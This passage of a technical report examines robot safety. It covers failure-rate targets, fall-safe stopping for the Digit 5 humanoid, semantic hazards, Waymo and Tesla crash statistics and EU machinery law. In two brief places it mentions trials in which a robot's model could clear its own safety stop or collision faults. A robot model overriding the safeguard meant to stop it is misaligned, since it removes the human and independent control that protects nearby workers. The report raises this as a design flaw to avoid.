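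These are very long times for a single robot, but 150 robots working 20 hours a day would accumulate about 1.1 million hours a year. Across that fleet, each level d function could fail dangerously from about once a year to once every nine years.

No company could establish such a rate just by running its robots. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if a particular safety function had never failed, the rule from Toyota's section would only put its failure rate below about one in 22,000 hours. Showing that it meets level d's upper limit would take around three million hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the components, any duplicate circuits and the share of faults the system detects in itself. They also have to control how the software is developed, because software fails through programming errors rather than wear, and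 one error can affect every robot at once.

### A certified arm and an uncertified policy

Mantis Robotics, a Californian company, already sells an arm with certified safety functions for work without a fence. The company's *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) says the arm has 47 safety functions, all at level d. The arm measures the distance to nearby moving objects and adjusts its speed accordingly. SGS Fimko, a Finnish certification company, issued the certificate.

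This is further than Digit 5 has got, but the arm's task is easier. The arm reaches 90 centimetres, carries up to 5 kilograms and is bolted down, so it doesn't have to balance while it stops.

The certificate covers the safety functions, and a buyer could run many different policies on top of them. One policy might put the wrong part in a machine, which no safety function is meant to prevent. Another might open the gripper in mid-swing. The arm can move at up to 10 metres a second, and a part released horizontally at half that speed, 1 metre above the floor, would land more than 2 metres away. The arm could obey every speed limit that applies near people and still hit someone with the part. Whoever installs the arm has to deal with that hazard separately, perhaps with a gripper that can't open while the arm is moving faster than a set speed.

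### Stopping a robot that can fall

A walking robot collapses when it loses power, whereas a fixed arm's brakes hold it still. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable around people and pose a bigger safety risk than similar wheeled machines.

Run-time assurance needs a trusted controller that can always reach a safe state. Digit's has to keep the robot balanced until it has stopped or sat down. If the learned walking controller does the balancing, the safety system relies on a policy without a safety proof, which run-time assurance is meant to avoid. A conventional controller would be easier to analyse, but someone would still have to show that it works with a heavy box in the robot's hands, on a slippery floor and halfway through a step.

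A simple calculation shows the difficulty. In a standard simplified model of walking, a robot can stop in one step by placing its foot a distance

$$s = v\sqrt{z/g}$$

ahead of its centre of mass, where $z$ is the height of the centre of mass and $g$ is gravity. At 1.0 metre a second and a height of 1 metre, this distance is about 32 centimetres. If a pallet is in the way, the robot needs another plan, and the monitor must have checked for one before it allowed that speed.

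The possibility of a fall also lowers the speed limit at a given distance. The 0.5-metre minimum in the example might suit a machine on wheels, but a robot as tall as Digit 5 could topple onto someone at that distance. With a minimum of 1.81 metres, the robot would need about 4.9 metres of clear space, instead of 3.6, to move at 1.0 metre a second.

Slowing down early helps with both problems. At half the speed, the step needed to stop is half as long. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, which presents a safety supplier's view, recommends safety zones that change with the robot's speed, the height of its centre of gravity and the friction of the floor. The robot would then slow down well before it needed an emergency stop. Sitting down is also sensible because a robot close to the floor has less far to fall, but it could still lose its balance while sitting down.

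### Hot tea and the distance monitor

A distance monitor also can't recognise semantic hazards, such as a robot moving a cup of hot tea towards a child. This weakness affects wheeled robots and fixed arms too.

In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Panasonic researcher Takeshi Ando proposes a way to make the checks cover such hazards. He would treat a VLA's output as a proposal that other parts of the system have the authority to refuse. Large models in a data centre could suggest plans but would have no direct control over stopping. On-site computers would approve, change or reject each proposal, and controllers in the robot would have final authority over motion and stopping.

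Each proposal would follow a fixed format, which Ando calls an Action Proposal Contract. For the tea, the proposal might list the task (hand the cup to the person at the table), the conditions that must hold first (the path is clear), limits on speed and force, and the model's confidence in its perception of the scene. It would expire after, say, half a second, so that the robot doesn't act on an old view of the room. It would also specify a fallback, such as stopping or asking for help, and whether a person has to approve the action. A record number would let engineers replay the decision after an accident.

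This is better than sending bare movement numbers to the arm, because a few lines of conventional code can check many of the entries. For example, if the site forbids the robot from handing anyone an open container and the model labels the object as an open cup, the code can reject the proposal and needs no information about scalds to do so.

However, the check depends on the model's label, so if the model mistakes the cup for a closed flask, the proposal passes. A temperature sensor in the gripper would check for this danger independently. A second model could look for other dangers, though it might make the same mistakes as the first. Ando writes that existing safety standards don't solve these semantic hazards. His paper sets out a design and a research agenda but reports no experiment showing how many dangerous proposals the checks would catch.

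Engineers can also prevent the problem by restricting the job. A robot that only moves closed plastic bins will never serve tea, whatever policy it runs. Much of the safety then comes from the narrow job, but the operator gives up some of the flexibility that might have been the reason to buy a general model.

### Stops cost output

If people pass close to the robot 20 times an hour and each encounter stops it for 30 seconds, it loses 10 minutes of every hour, or 17% of its working time. The clear space it needs to move at full speed can also be longer than the gap between two workstations, so in a busy aisle it might move slowly for most of the day.

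These losses give managers a reason to shorten the safety distance or put the barriers back. Velagapudi's answer is a graded response, in which Digit moves aside or waits instead of shutting down and needing a restart. Agility has not published how much work Digit 5 completes with people around it, so it is unknown how much this approach reduces the losses.

The policy affects how often the robot has to stop, even though the safety argument leaves it out. A policy that plans a route around a group of workers triggers fewer stops than one that walks up to them and relies on the monitor. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that if a robot has to fall back on collision avoidance, an earlier decision has already gone wrong. That seems right as a guide to improving the policy, and engineers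 could use a log of the monitor's interventions to find which decisions to examine. The robot would still need the monitor, because no amount of training will remove every bad decision.

### When the detector is learned too

Agility uses machine learning to detect people, and Digit 5's safety controller can react only to people who are detected. The earlier difficulty of defining a person in camera images therefore also applies to the safety system, and nobody can prove that the detector always finds people.

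A low hardware failure rate doesn't show that a robot will detect people reliably, because the network can overlook someone crouching behind a pallet even when the computer works perfectly. Suppose a robot encounters people ten times an hour and its detector misses one person in a million. That is one miss every 100,000 hours, ten times the highest failure rate allowed at level d. To meet that limit, the detector could miss at most one person in ten million, and showing this by trials alone would take about 30 million encounters without a miss. Many misses would be harmless because the policy might avoid the person anyway, but a safety function can't depend on that.

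Combining different sensors makes the target more realistic. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million encounters. If the second detector misses a tenth of the people the first one misses, the rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. A camera and a distance sensor are less likely than two cameras to miss the same person, but a pallet can hide a person from both.

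A simpler sensor can also work without identifying people. Mantis says its system monitors for moving objects in general, so it doesn't have to tell a worker from a trolley. This causes more unnecessary stops, but they may be acceptable at short range, where a missed person is in the most danger.

Agility acknowledges that learned detection needs its own evidence. It wants to measure how often the models fail and why, detect failures as they happen, and keep checking after installation in case performance declines. These aims are sensible, but the company has not yet published a miss rate for Digit 5.

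### What is left of the narrow policy's advantage

A separate safety system removes most of the narrow policy's advantage for hazards that a monitor can measure, such as speed, force and position. An arm that can't leave its cell is equally confined whether ACT or Claude controls it. The safety system has to be independent of the model, though, unlike the stop in Apple's trials, which the model could clear.

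A narrow policy keeps its advantage where the safety monitor can't usefully measure the hazard and the job is narrow enough for the company to ban dangerous objects. In a home, a general model is probably better at recognising hazards, but nobody can certify that it will recognise them every time. Predictable behaviour also saves money when every unexpected action causes the robot to stop.

Small learned models also remain on the robot. A large general model might decide which bin Digit should fetch, while a small controller keeps it upright and a specialised detector detects people. On a legged robot, the safety system depends on both the controller and the detector, so testing and proof would be best focused on them.

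## The accident record of driverless cars and workplace robots

Public evidence about injuries is plentiful for driverless cars but scarce for warehouse robots and humanoids. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Companies in the United States must report crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The mileage and crash reports are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the same streets. They don't show whether a narrow or a broad model is safer, because the companies differ in too many other ways and Waymo's system draws on both.

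### What Waymo's cars run on

At first sight, Waymo's system seems narrow and in-house. The company develops the driving software itself, the software does nothing but drive, and the service runs only in approved areas for which Waymo has detailed maps.

However, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large foundation model with three parts. The first combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance measurement) for fast reactions. The second is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on driving data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, this model can signal that the car should take another route, even if the lane next to the fire is physically clear. The third part uses the output of the other two to propose a path.

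These models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate the large "teacher" models, a method called distillation. A separate layer in the car checks every proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that this layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws but is itself based on AI. The layer would be much harder to verify than a few lines of code that cap a robot arm's speed.

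Waymo built its system in-house and uses it only for driving, but the system derives partly from general models, so it is closest to a fine-tuned specialist. Its record isn't evidence for training small models from scratch. It also isn't evidence for letting a general model drive, since Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial reasoning.

Waymo says the industry began with separate modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models, but its main crash statistics pool all its software versions, so they can't show whether the larger models made the cars safer.

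### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a human benchmark, an estimate of how often average drivers would crash over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

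The categories overlap and include crashes that other drivers caused. An injury counts whether the person was in the Waymo, in another vehicle or on foot.

Waymo's researchers built the benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They counted only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the injury crash rate for human drivers, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%.

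The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a company's fleet rate counts how often its own vehicles crash over the miles they drive. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with crashes per mile would make human drivers in this example look twice as safe as they are. The national figures for 2022 were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

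The 95% reduction is based on only about three serious crashes for Waymo, as implied by the percentages, where the benchmark predicts 58. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, and even 8.8 would be about 85% below the benchmark. The 100% reduction Waymo lists for Atlanta is weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's total could also rise, because it needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and can't always get one in time.

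An earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer data show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. The reduction in rear-end crashes was only 48%.

Waymo's own researchers led that work, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did an independent study. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that its researchers read reports of 736 crashes from several companies and kept the 22% that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*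 (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

This reduction varied widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports an injury-crash rate in San Francisco 90% lower than the human rate. The two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash, so neither percentage is a general measure of how much safer the cars are.

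The institute's study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, and hit the vehicle in front 91% less often. The first finding is evidence against the common suspicion that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause other drivers to hit them.

### Objections to the comparison

Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passenger to injure, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect of empty cars in 167 driverless crashes, most of them Waymo's. Someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes with a passenger in the driverless car and 14% of those without, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human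 drivers' crashes.

That matters, but it is too small to explain Waymo's result. In Jang's sample, 28% of all the driverless crashes caused an injury. If every car had carried a passenger and that share had been 44%, Waymo's injury rate would have risen from 0.67 to about 1.0 per million miles. Even without the adjustment for unreported human crashes, that rate would be about 59% below the benchmark. This is a rough estimate that deliberately favours the human drivers. Airbags also open whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injuries.

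Other critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver, who may be distracted or have an old car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) summarises their argument that the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that partly answers this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That study doesn't isolate sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to do so. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day either.

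Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary statistics can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. A low average can indeed hide a specific fault, as Toyota's cup task showed for robot arms. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that Waymo had to recall more than 1,200 cars because faulty software made them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. A software fault can be in every car in the fleet, whereas a person who misjudges a gate affects only one car.

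In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted the transport researcher David Zipper as saying that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. The insurance institute's study has since weakened that view for Waymo, but it still seems right for every other company.

### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla also develops its driving system in-house, but it relies on cameras and on a network trained largely end to end, from images to driving commands. Wayve, a British company, also uses an end-to-end approach and supplies its model to carmakers. Waymo argues that cameras alone aren't enough and that purely end-to-end networks are too hard to inspect. The data don't allow a comparison of the three companies' crash rates, which would be a useful test of that argument.

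Wayve has no public crash rate to compare. The insurance institute found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Jayaraj describes Wayve's GAIA-3, a 15-billion-parameter model that generates driving scenes for testing, and Waymo (2026) has announced a generative model for the same purpose. Simulation can expose faults before a car is deployed, but it can't measure how often the car crashes on the road.

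Tesla's crash reports are public, but several differences affect the comparison. The counts in the table come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter whose author is critical of Tesla. The early mileage estimate comes from *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs).

| Service | Human supervision | Miles | Reported crashes |
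|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | Remote staff can advise the car | 271.3 million to June 2026 | 797 in one six-month period |
| Tesla robotaxis with a monitor | An employee in the car can intervene | About 500,000 from July to November 2025 | 9 in those months, 19 in all |
| Tesla robotaxis without a monitor | Remote staff can drive the car | Nearly 2 million to September 2026 | 24 |

Anyone who ranked the companies by number of crashes would put Tesla far ahead of Waymo, simply because its fleet is so much smaller.

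Crash rates can also mislead. Jacobs calculates that Tesla's nine early crashes in 500,000 miles amount to one every 55,000 miles, and compares this with a police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for people. But the human figure counts crashes when it should count crashed vehicles, which would give about one every 300,000 miles nationally. The nine crashes also include some that a driver might never report. If only 22% were reportable, as in the insurance institute's sample, Tesla would have had two, or about 4 per million miles, which is roughly the institute's human rate. If all nine were reportable, the rate would be 18 per million. The true figure is probably well above 4, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in 2025. Even nine crashes are too few to give a precise rate.

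The reports can be wrong about who was driving. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was steering the Tesla, although the company had told NHTSA that the automated system was engaged. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two cases, including one in which the operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence. A researcher who trusted the forms would blame the driving model for the operator's mistake. Companies also fill in the forms differently. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "None" alone returned 455 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 and one from all other companies combined.

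News reports often mix testing with ordinary service. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of these happened in driverless service, all at about 8 kilometres an hour or less. The two crashes with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board.

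Tesla's customers use a related system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires them to watch the road and take over when needed. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in which Tesla reported that this system or its older Autopilot was on, though redactions hide many details. A system can be on during a crash without having caused it. Tesla claims that cars using the supervised system have far fewer major collisions than human drivers, based on a comparison figure that Tesla builds from national data. But an alert driver prevents some of the software's mistakes from becoming crashes, so the record reflects the software and the driver together, and we can't use it to predict how the software would perform alone.

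### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet gives little evidence about them. The rule from Toyota's robot trials applies to miles as well as runs. To rule out a rate of $r$ deaths per mile with 95% confidence, a fleet has to drive about $3/r$ miles without a death.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US road death rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. NHTSA's estimate for 2024 was about 1.2. The other rates in the next table are Waymo's human benchmarks.

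| Event | Human rate | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Crash that opens an airbag | 1.61 per million miles | 1.9 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million |

Waymo's cars have driven more than 250 million miles and have been involved in at least one fatal crash. *Data*, a news article from Arizona, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car struck him and drove off. The calculation includes such deaths because the human rate also counts deaths caused by someone else. With one death, a fleet needs about 395 million miles to rule out a death rate as high as the human one, and more with each further death. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't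 driven far enough to judge deaths separately. It also advises against comparing its cars with the national average, which includes rural roads and freeways.

Smaller fleets provide much less evidence. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports Tesla's claim about its first driverless miles. Tesla's head of AI software said that in the incidents Tesla did report, other road users had hit stationary Teslas. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would average only 1.4 injury crashes over 380,000 miles, with about a 24% chance of none. Even if "notable" means any crash with an injury, the claim is consistent with Teslas driving no better than people.

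### Injuries from robots at work

Official records of workplace robot accidents go back much further than those of driverless car accidents, but contain less detail. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched the government's census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths over 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths, and in 78% the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance.

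*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in employers' reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 27, mostly fractured legs and feet. Employers file these reports only when a worker loses an eye or other body part or is hospitalized, so bruises and near misses don't appear.

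Neither study can give an injury rate per hour of robot work, because nobody records those hours nationally. A company that moves its robots out from behind fences exposes people to them more without buying any new ones, and that change would not show up in the official statistics.

The records also rarely include the kind of software that controlled the machine. Most of the robots in Layne's period repeated programmed motions, and Rachman and colleagues write that single-purpose machines still make up most of the roughly 5 million industrial robots in use. The deaths therefore can't be evidence against narrow learned policies, let alone foundation models. In many cases the software may have made little difference. If a technician is inside the cell when the arm restarts, the arm can kill them as easily under an ordinary program as under a neural network, and cutting the power before anyone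 enters protects them in either case.

Robots can also affect injuries without touching anyone. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran's *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* reported about 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without, but 77% more minor ones. Robots take over some of the walking and heavy lifting, while people do more repetitive work at a faster pace. A robot like Amazon's stowing machine may spare people the step ladder, but whether it makes the work safer also depends on how quickly managers expect them to do the remaining jobs.

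### Humanoid incidents and the Figure lawsuit

Most public evidence about humanoids consists of videos and company statements. In February 2025 a Unitree H1, a humanoid from a Chinese manufacturer, lurched towards spectators at a festival in Tianjin before staff pulled it back. The organisers blamed a "robot failure", a description that does not identify what failed.

Later that year another H1, hanging from a support, thrashed its arms and legs close to two people. Its owner, the robot-fighting company REK, said the team had run a whole-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. If so, the policy was working in conditions far from its training, and the feet had no floor to push against when it made corrections. Such a policy may be small and narrow, like Digit's walking controller. Checking that the feet are carrying weight before starting the policy could prevent this kind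 of accident, whatever model is running.

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, sued the company in federal court in November 2025. He alleges that he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that the company weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors, and that it dismissed him days after his most direct written complaints.

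Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. His complaint and the company's reply are statements by opposing parties, not findings by a court or a safety agency. Test records of the robot's impact forces and a log of the refrigerator incident would be much stronger evidence. Even if a court accepted every allegation, the case would be about how the company managed a powerful machine, and it wouldn't show that another type of model would have been safer.

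More incidents are likely because there are more humanoids. Rachman and colleagues give shipments of about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. At the same number of accidents per robot, the robots shipped in 2026 would have about 33 times as many accidents as those shipped in 2024.

### Comparing models with accident data

The accident record supports limiting where a robot operates until there is evidence that it is safe elsewhere. Waymo's results come from streets the company selected, and in May 2026 it paused its freeway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites. A general-purpose robot working in any home would have no equivalent list of approved places. The record also supports requiring companies to publish miles driven or hours worked along with their accidents. David Harkey, the insurance institute's president, considers the present reporting system inadequate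 for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

To learn anything about model type, investigators would also need to know which version was running, whether a person was supervising or steering, and whether a separate safety system intervened. The fairest test would assign two models at random to identical cars on the same streets. Amazon ran a similar randomized test with two versions of its picking software. But if one version of a driving model had Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other were 20% safer, Waymo would need to drive about 530 million miles with each, nearly four times its total so far, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

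## The EU Machinery Regulation and the robot safety standards

European law requires anyone who puts a robot on the market in the European Union to show that the whole machine is safe, whatever kind of model controls it. How much independent checking the robot needs depends mostly on whether learned software performs a safety function.

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. On 20 January 2027, it replaces an older directive. Amendments in 2024 and July 2026 did not change that date. However, a 2026 document from the Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, contains a further proposal on digital documents and technical specifications. Dealers can keep selling individual robots that reached the EU market lawfully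 under the old directive.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The duties fall on the "manufacturer", which includes a company that builds a machine for its own use, so developing a robot in-house doesn't avoid them. A bare arm that can't yet do a specific job is "partly completed machinery", and its maker supplies assembly instructions. The integrator, the company that combines the arm with a gripper, a policy and safety equipment, normally becomes the manufacturer of the finished robot.

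Suppose an arm moves metal parts from a bin to a machine, next to a walkway. The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment:

1. It sets the limits of the job, including misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a worker reaching into the bin while the arm is running.
2. It lists the hazards, such as a crushed hand or a falling part.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be, and decides which risks it has to reduce.
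4. It removes hazards by design where it can, for example with a slower arm. Next come guards and protective devices, and only then warnings about the remaining risk.

The regulation also requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, that parts not fall from the gripper, and that a lost network connection not put anyone in danger. The last rule matters to anyone who runs a rented model on a remote server. A robot in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stop only if this creates no hazard. A robot whose model could clear its own collision faults, as in Apple's trials, would need good evidence that nobody was within reach.

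The Machinery Regulation has extra rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with some autonomy. They must stay within their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct them at all times. A few lines of code can keep a machine within its movement space. The task is harder to define for a vision-language-action model (VLA) that accepts any spoken instruction, because a task such as "move the object I name" could include moving a knife.

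The manufacturer records all this in technical documentation and keeps it for at least ten years. If sensor data control safety-related operations, the documentation must also describe the system's limits, data and testing. Authorities can demand the source code when they need it to check compliance, but the regulation defines source code as something humans can understand. This definition fits a speed cap written in ordinary code much better than it fits a model's seven billion parameters.

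For most machines, including ordinary industrial robots, the manufacturer carries out the final assessment itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The CE mark on such a robot is therefore the manufacturer's own claim, not certification as this report uses the term.

### Changing the model after sale

A new control policy can change what a robot does without altering any hardware. The Machinery Regulation covers digital changes, but an update counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. That hazard or risk must also call for either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

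Suppose the factory installs a policy that also handles long steel bars. The bars swing over the walkway, so the factory needs a second scanner to detect people, and connecting it requires changing the safety controller. If the original manufacturer hadn't planned for this, the factory takes over the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. Retraining the policy to pick the same parts more reliably would not transfer those duties.

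The manufacturer can plan updates in advance, but then its risk assessment has to cover them. That is difficult with a rented model that the supplier may replace at a few weeks' notice, because the manufacturer can foresee a replacement but can't assess a model that doesn't exist yet. The robot must also keep evidence of software changes, and a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

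### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The regulation requires an independent assessment for six categories of product. Two concern systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the requirement applies only to that system, not the entire robot.

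A notified body, an organisation that a government has designated for this work, carries out the assessment. It can examine the design and a sample, audit the manufacturer's quality system, or inspect the individual machine.

Most robot policies are frozen, meaning their parameters stay fixed after training. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen model that performs a safety function needs a notified body.

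The testing company Intertek takes the broad view. Its *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that a model with fixed parameters may still count as self-evolving if training has taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. A longer article, Intertek (2025), acknowledges that most machine learning models are static once deployed, so this reading would extend the rule to far more products. Intertek sells services to companies that have to comply, so it has a commercial interest in how the rule is read.

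The wording seems to favour a narrower reading. "Self-evolving" would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches" if it covered every trained model. The regulation also refers to a "learning phase" and an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, which suggests change after sale.

But the narrow reading would leave the category nearly empty. The regulation forbids changes to a safety function's settings during learning if they could lead to a hazard, so few manufacturers would let a safety function keep learning in use. The reasons for an independent check also apply to frozen models, which can still fail to detect someone.

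Official guidance hasn't settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by a machine-safety software company, reports that on 5 November 2026 an expert group endorsed four draft chapters of the official guide, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The guide's editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The finished guide won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Until the question is settled, a company that relies on a frozen model for safety would be wise to budget for assessment by a notified body.

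Some frozen models may also need an independent assessment. The regulation's second list includes separately sold devices for detecting people. Makers can assess these themselves only if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) records officials confirming that makers are not exempt when standards are late. A learned detector sold as a separate safety device would therefore need an independent assessment until such standards exist, even if it isn't self-evolving.

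### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has strict rules for "high-risk" systems. These rules were going to apply to some machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it came into force on 27 July 2026.

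The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk rules don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), these must cover risk management, data, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-safety organisation, concludes that the duties remain but that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

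The new requirements will cover an AI system only if it is a safety component or a product in its own right, and the law also requires an independent assessment. Under the Omnibus, software used solely for convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that moves heavy parts could fall under that exception. But if the robot needs no independent assessment, the policy still isn't high-risk under this rule.

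If a frozen model built into a robot doesn't count as "self-evolving", it may be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements, even when people's safety depends on it. The manufacturer would still have to show that the safety function works.

Robots can also become subject to the AI Act through other uses. For example, the Act classifies software that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, and the rules for such software apply from 2 December 2027. A robot that scored the people working beside it could fall under these rules, regardless of which model controlled its movements.

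### ISO 10218 and the unfinished standards

The law sets goals, and standards describe ways to meet them. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the complete application, including the gripper, the parts it handles, the guards and the layout of the cell. The 2025 edition makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, and adds cybersecurity requirements. The standard applies to a robot arm regardless of which policy controls it, but it doesn't provide a method for showing that a neural network detects people reliably enough.

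Two other projects are meant to fill gaps:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their applications | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Mobile robots that have to balance actively | Working draft in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in functional safety, with requirements, guidance and examples | In development in 2025 |

ISO 25785-1 concerns robots such as Digit. Digit 5 is due on general sale by the end of 2027, so Agility may have to assemble much of its safety evidence before the standard is final. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is more relevant to machine learning systems that detect people. It will be a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject isn't ready for a full standard.

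In the EU, a machine that follows a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A 2024 court ruling on public access to standards raised copyright issues that delayed the listing of many standards that originated at ISO. According to the European Commission's minutes from April 2025, the problem was not fully resolved. At the same meeting, a representative of Europe's standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that few machines used AI for safety. In August 2026 EUROGIP reported that standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation were still unavailable. Once the AI Act's standards are ready, manufacturers can use those in the meantime.

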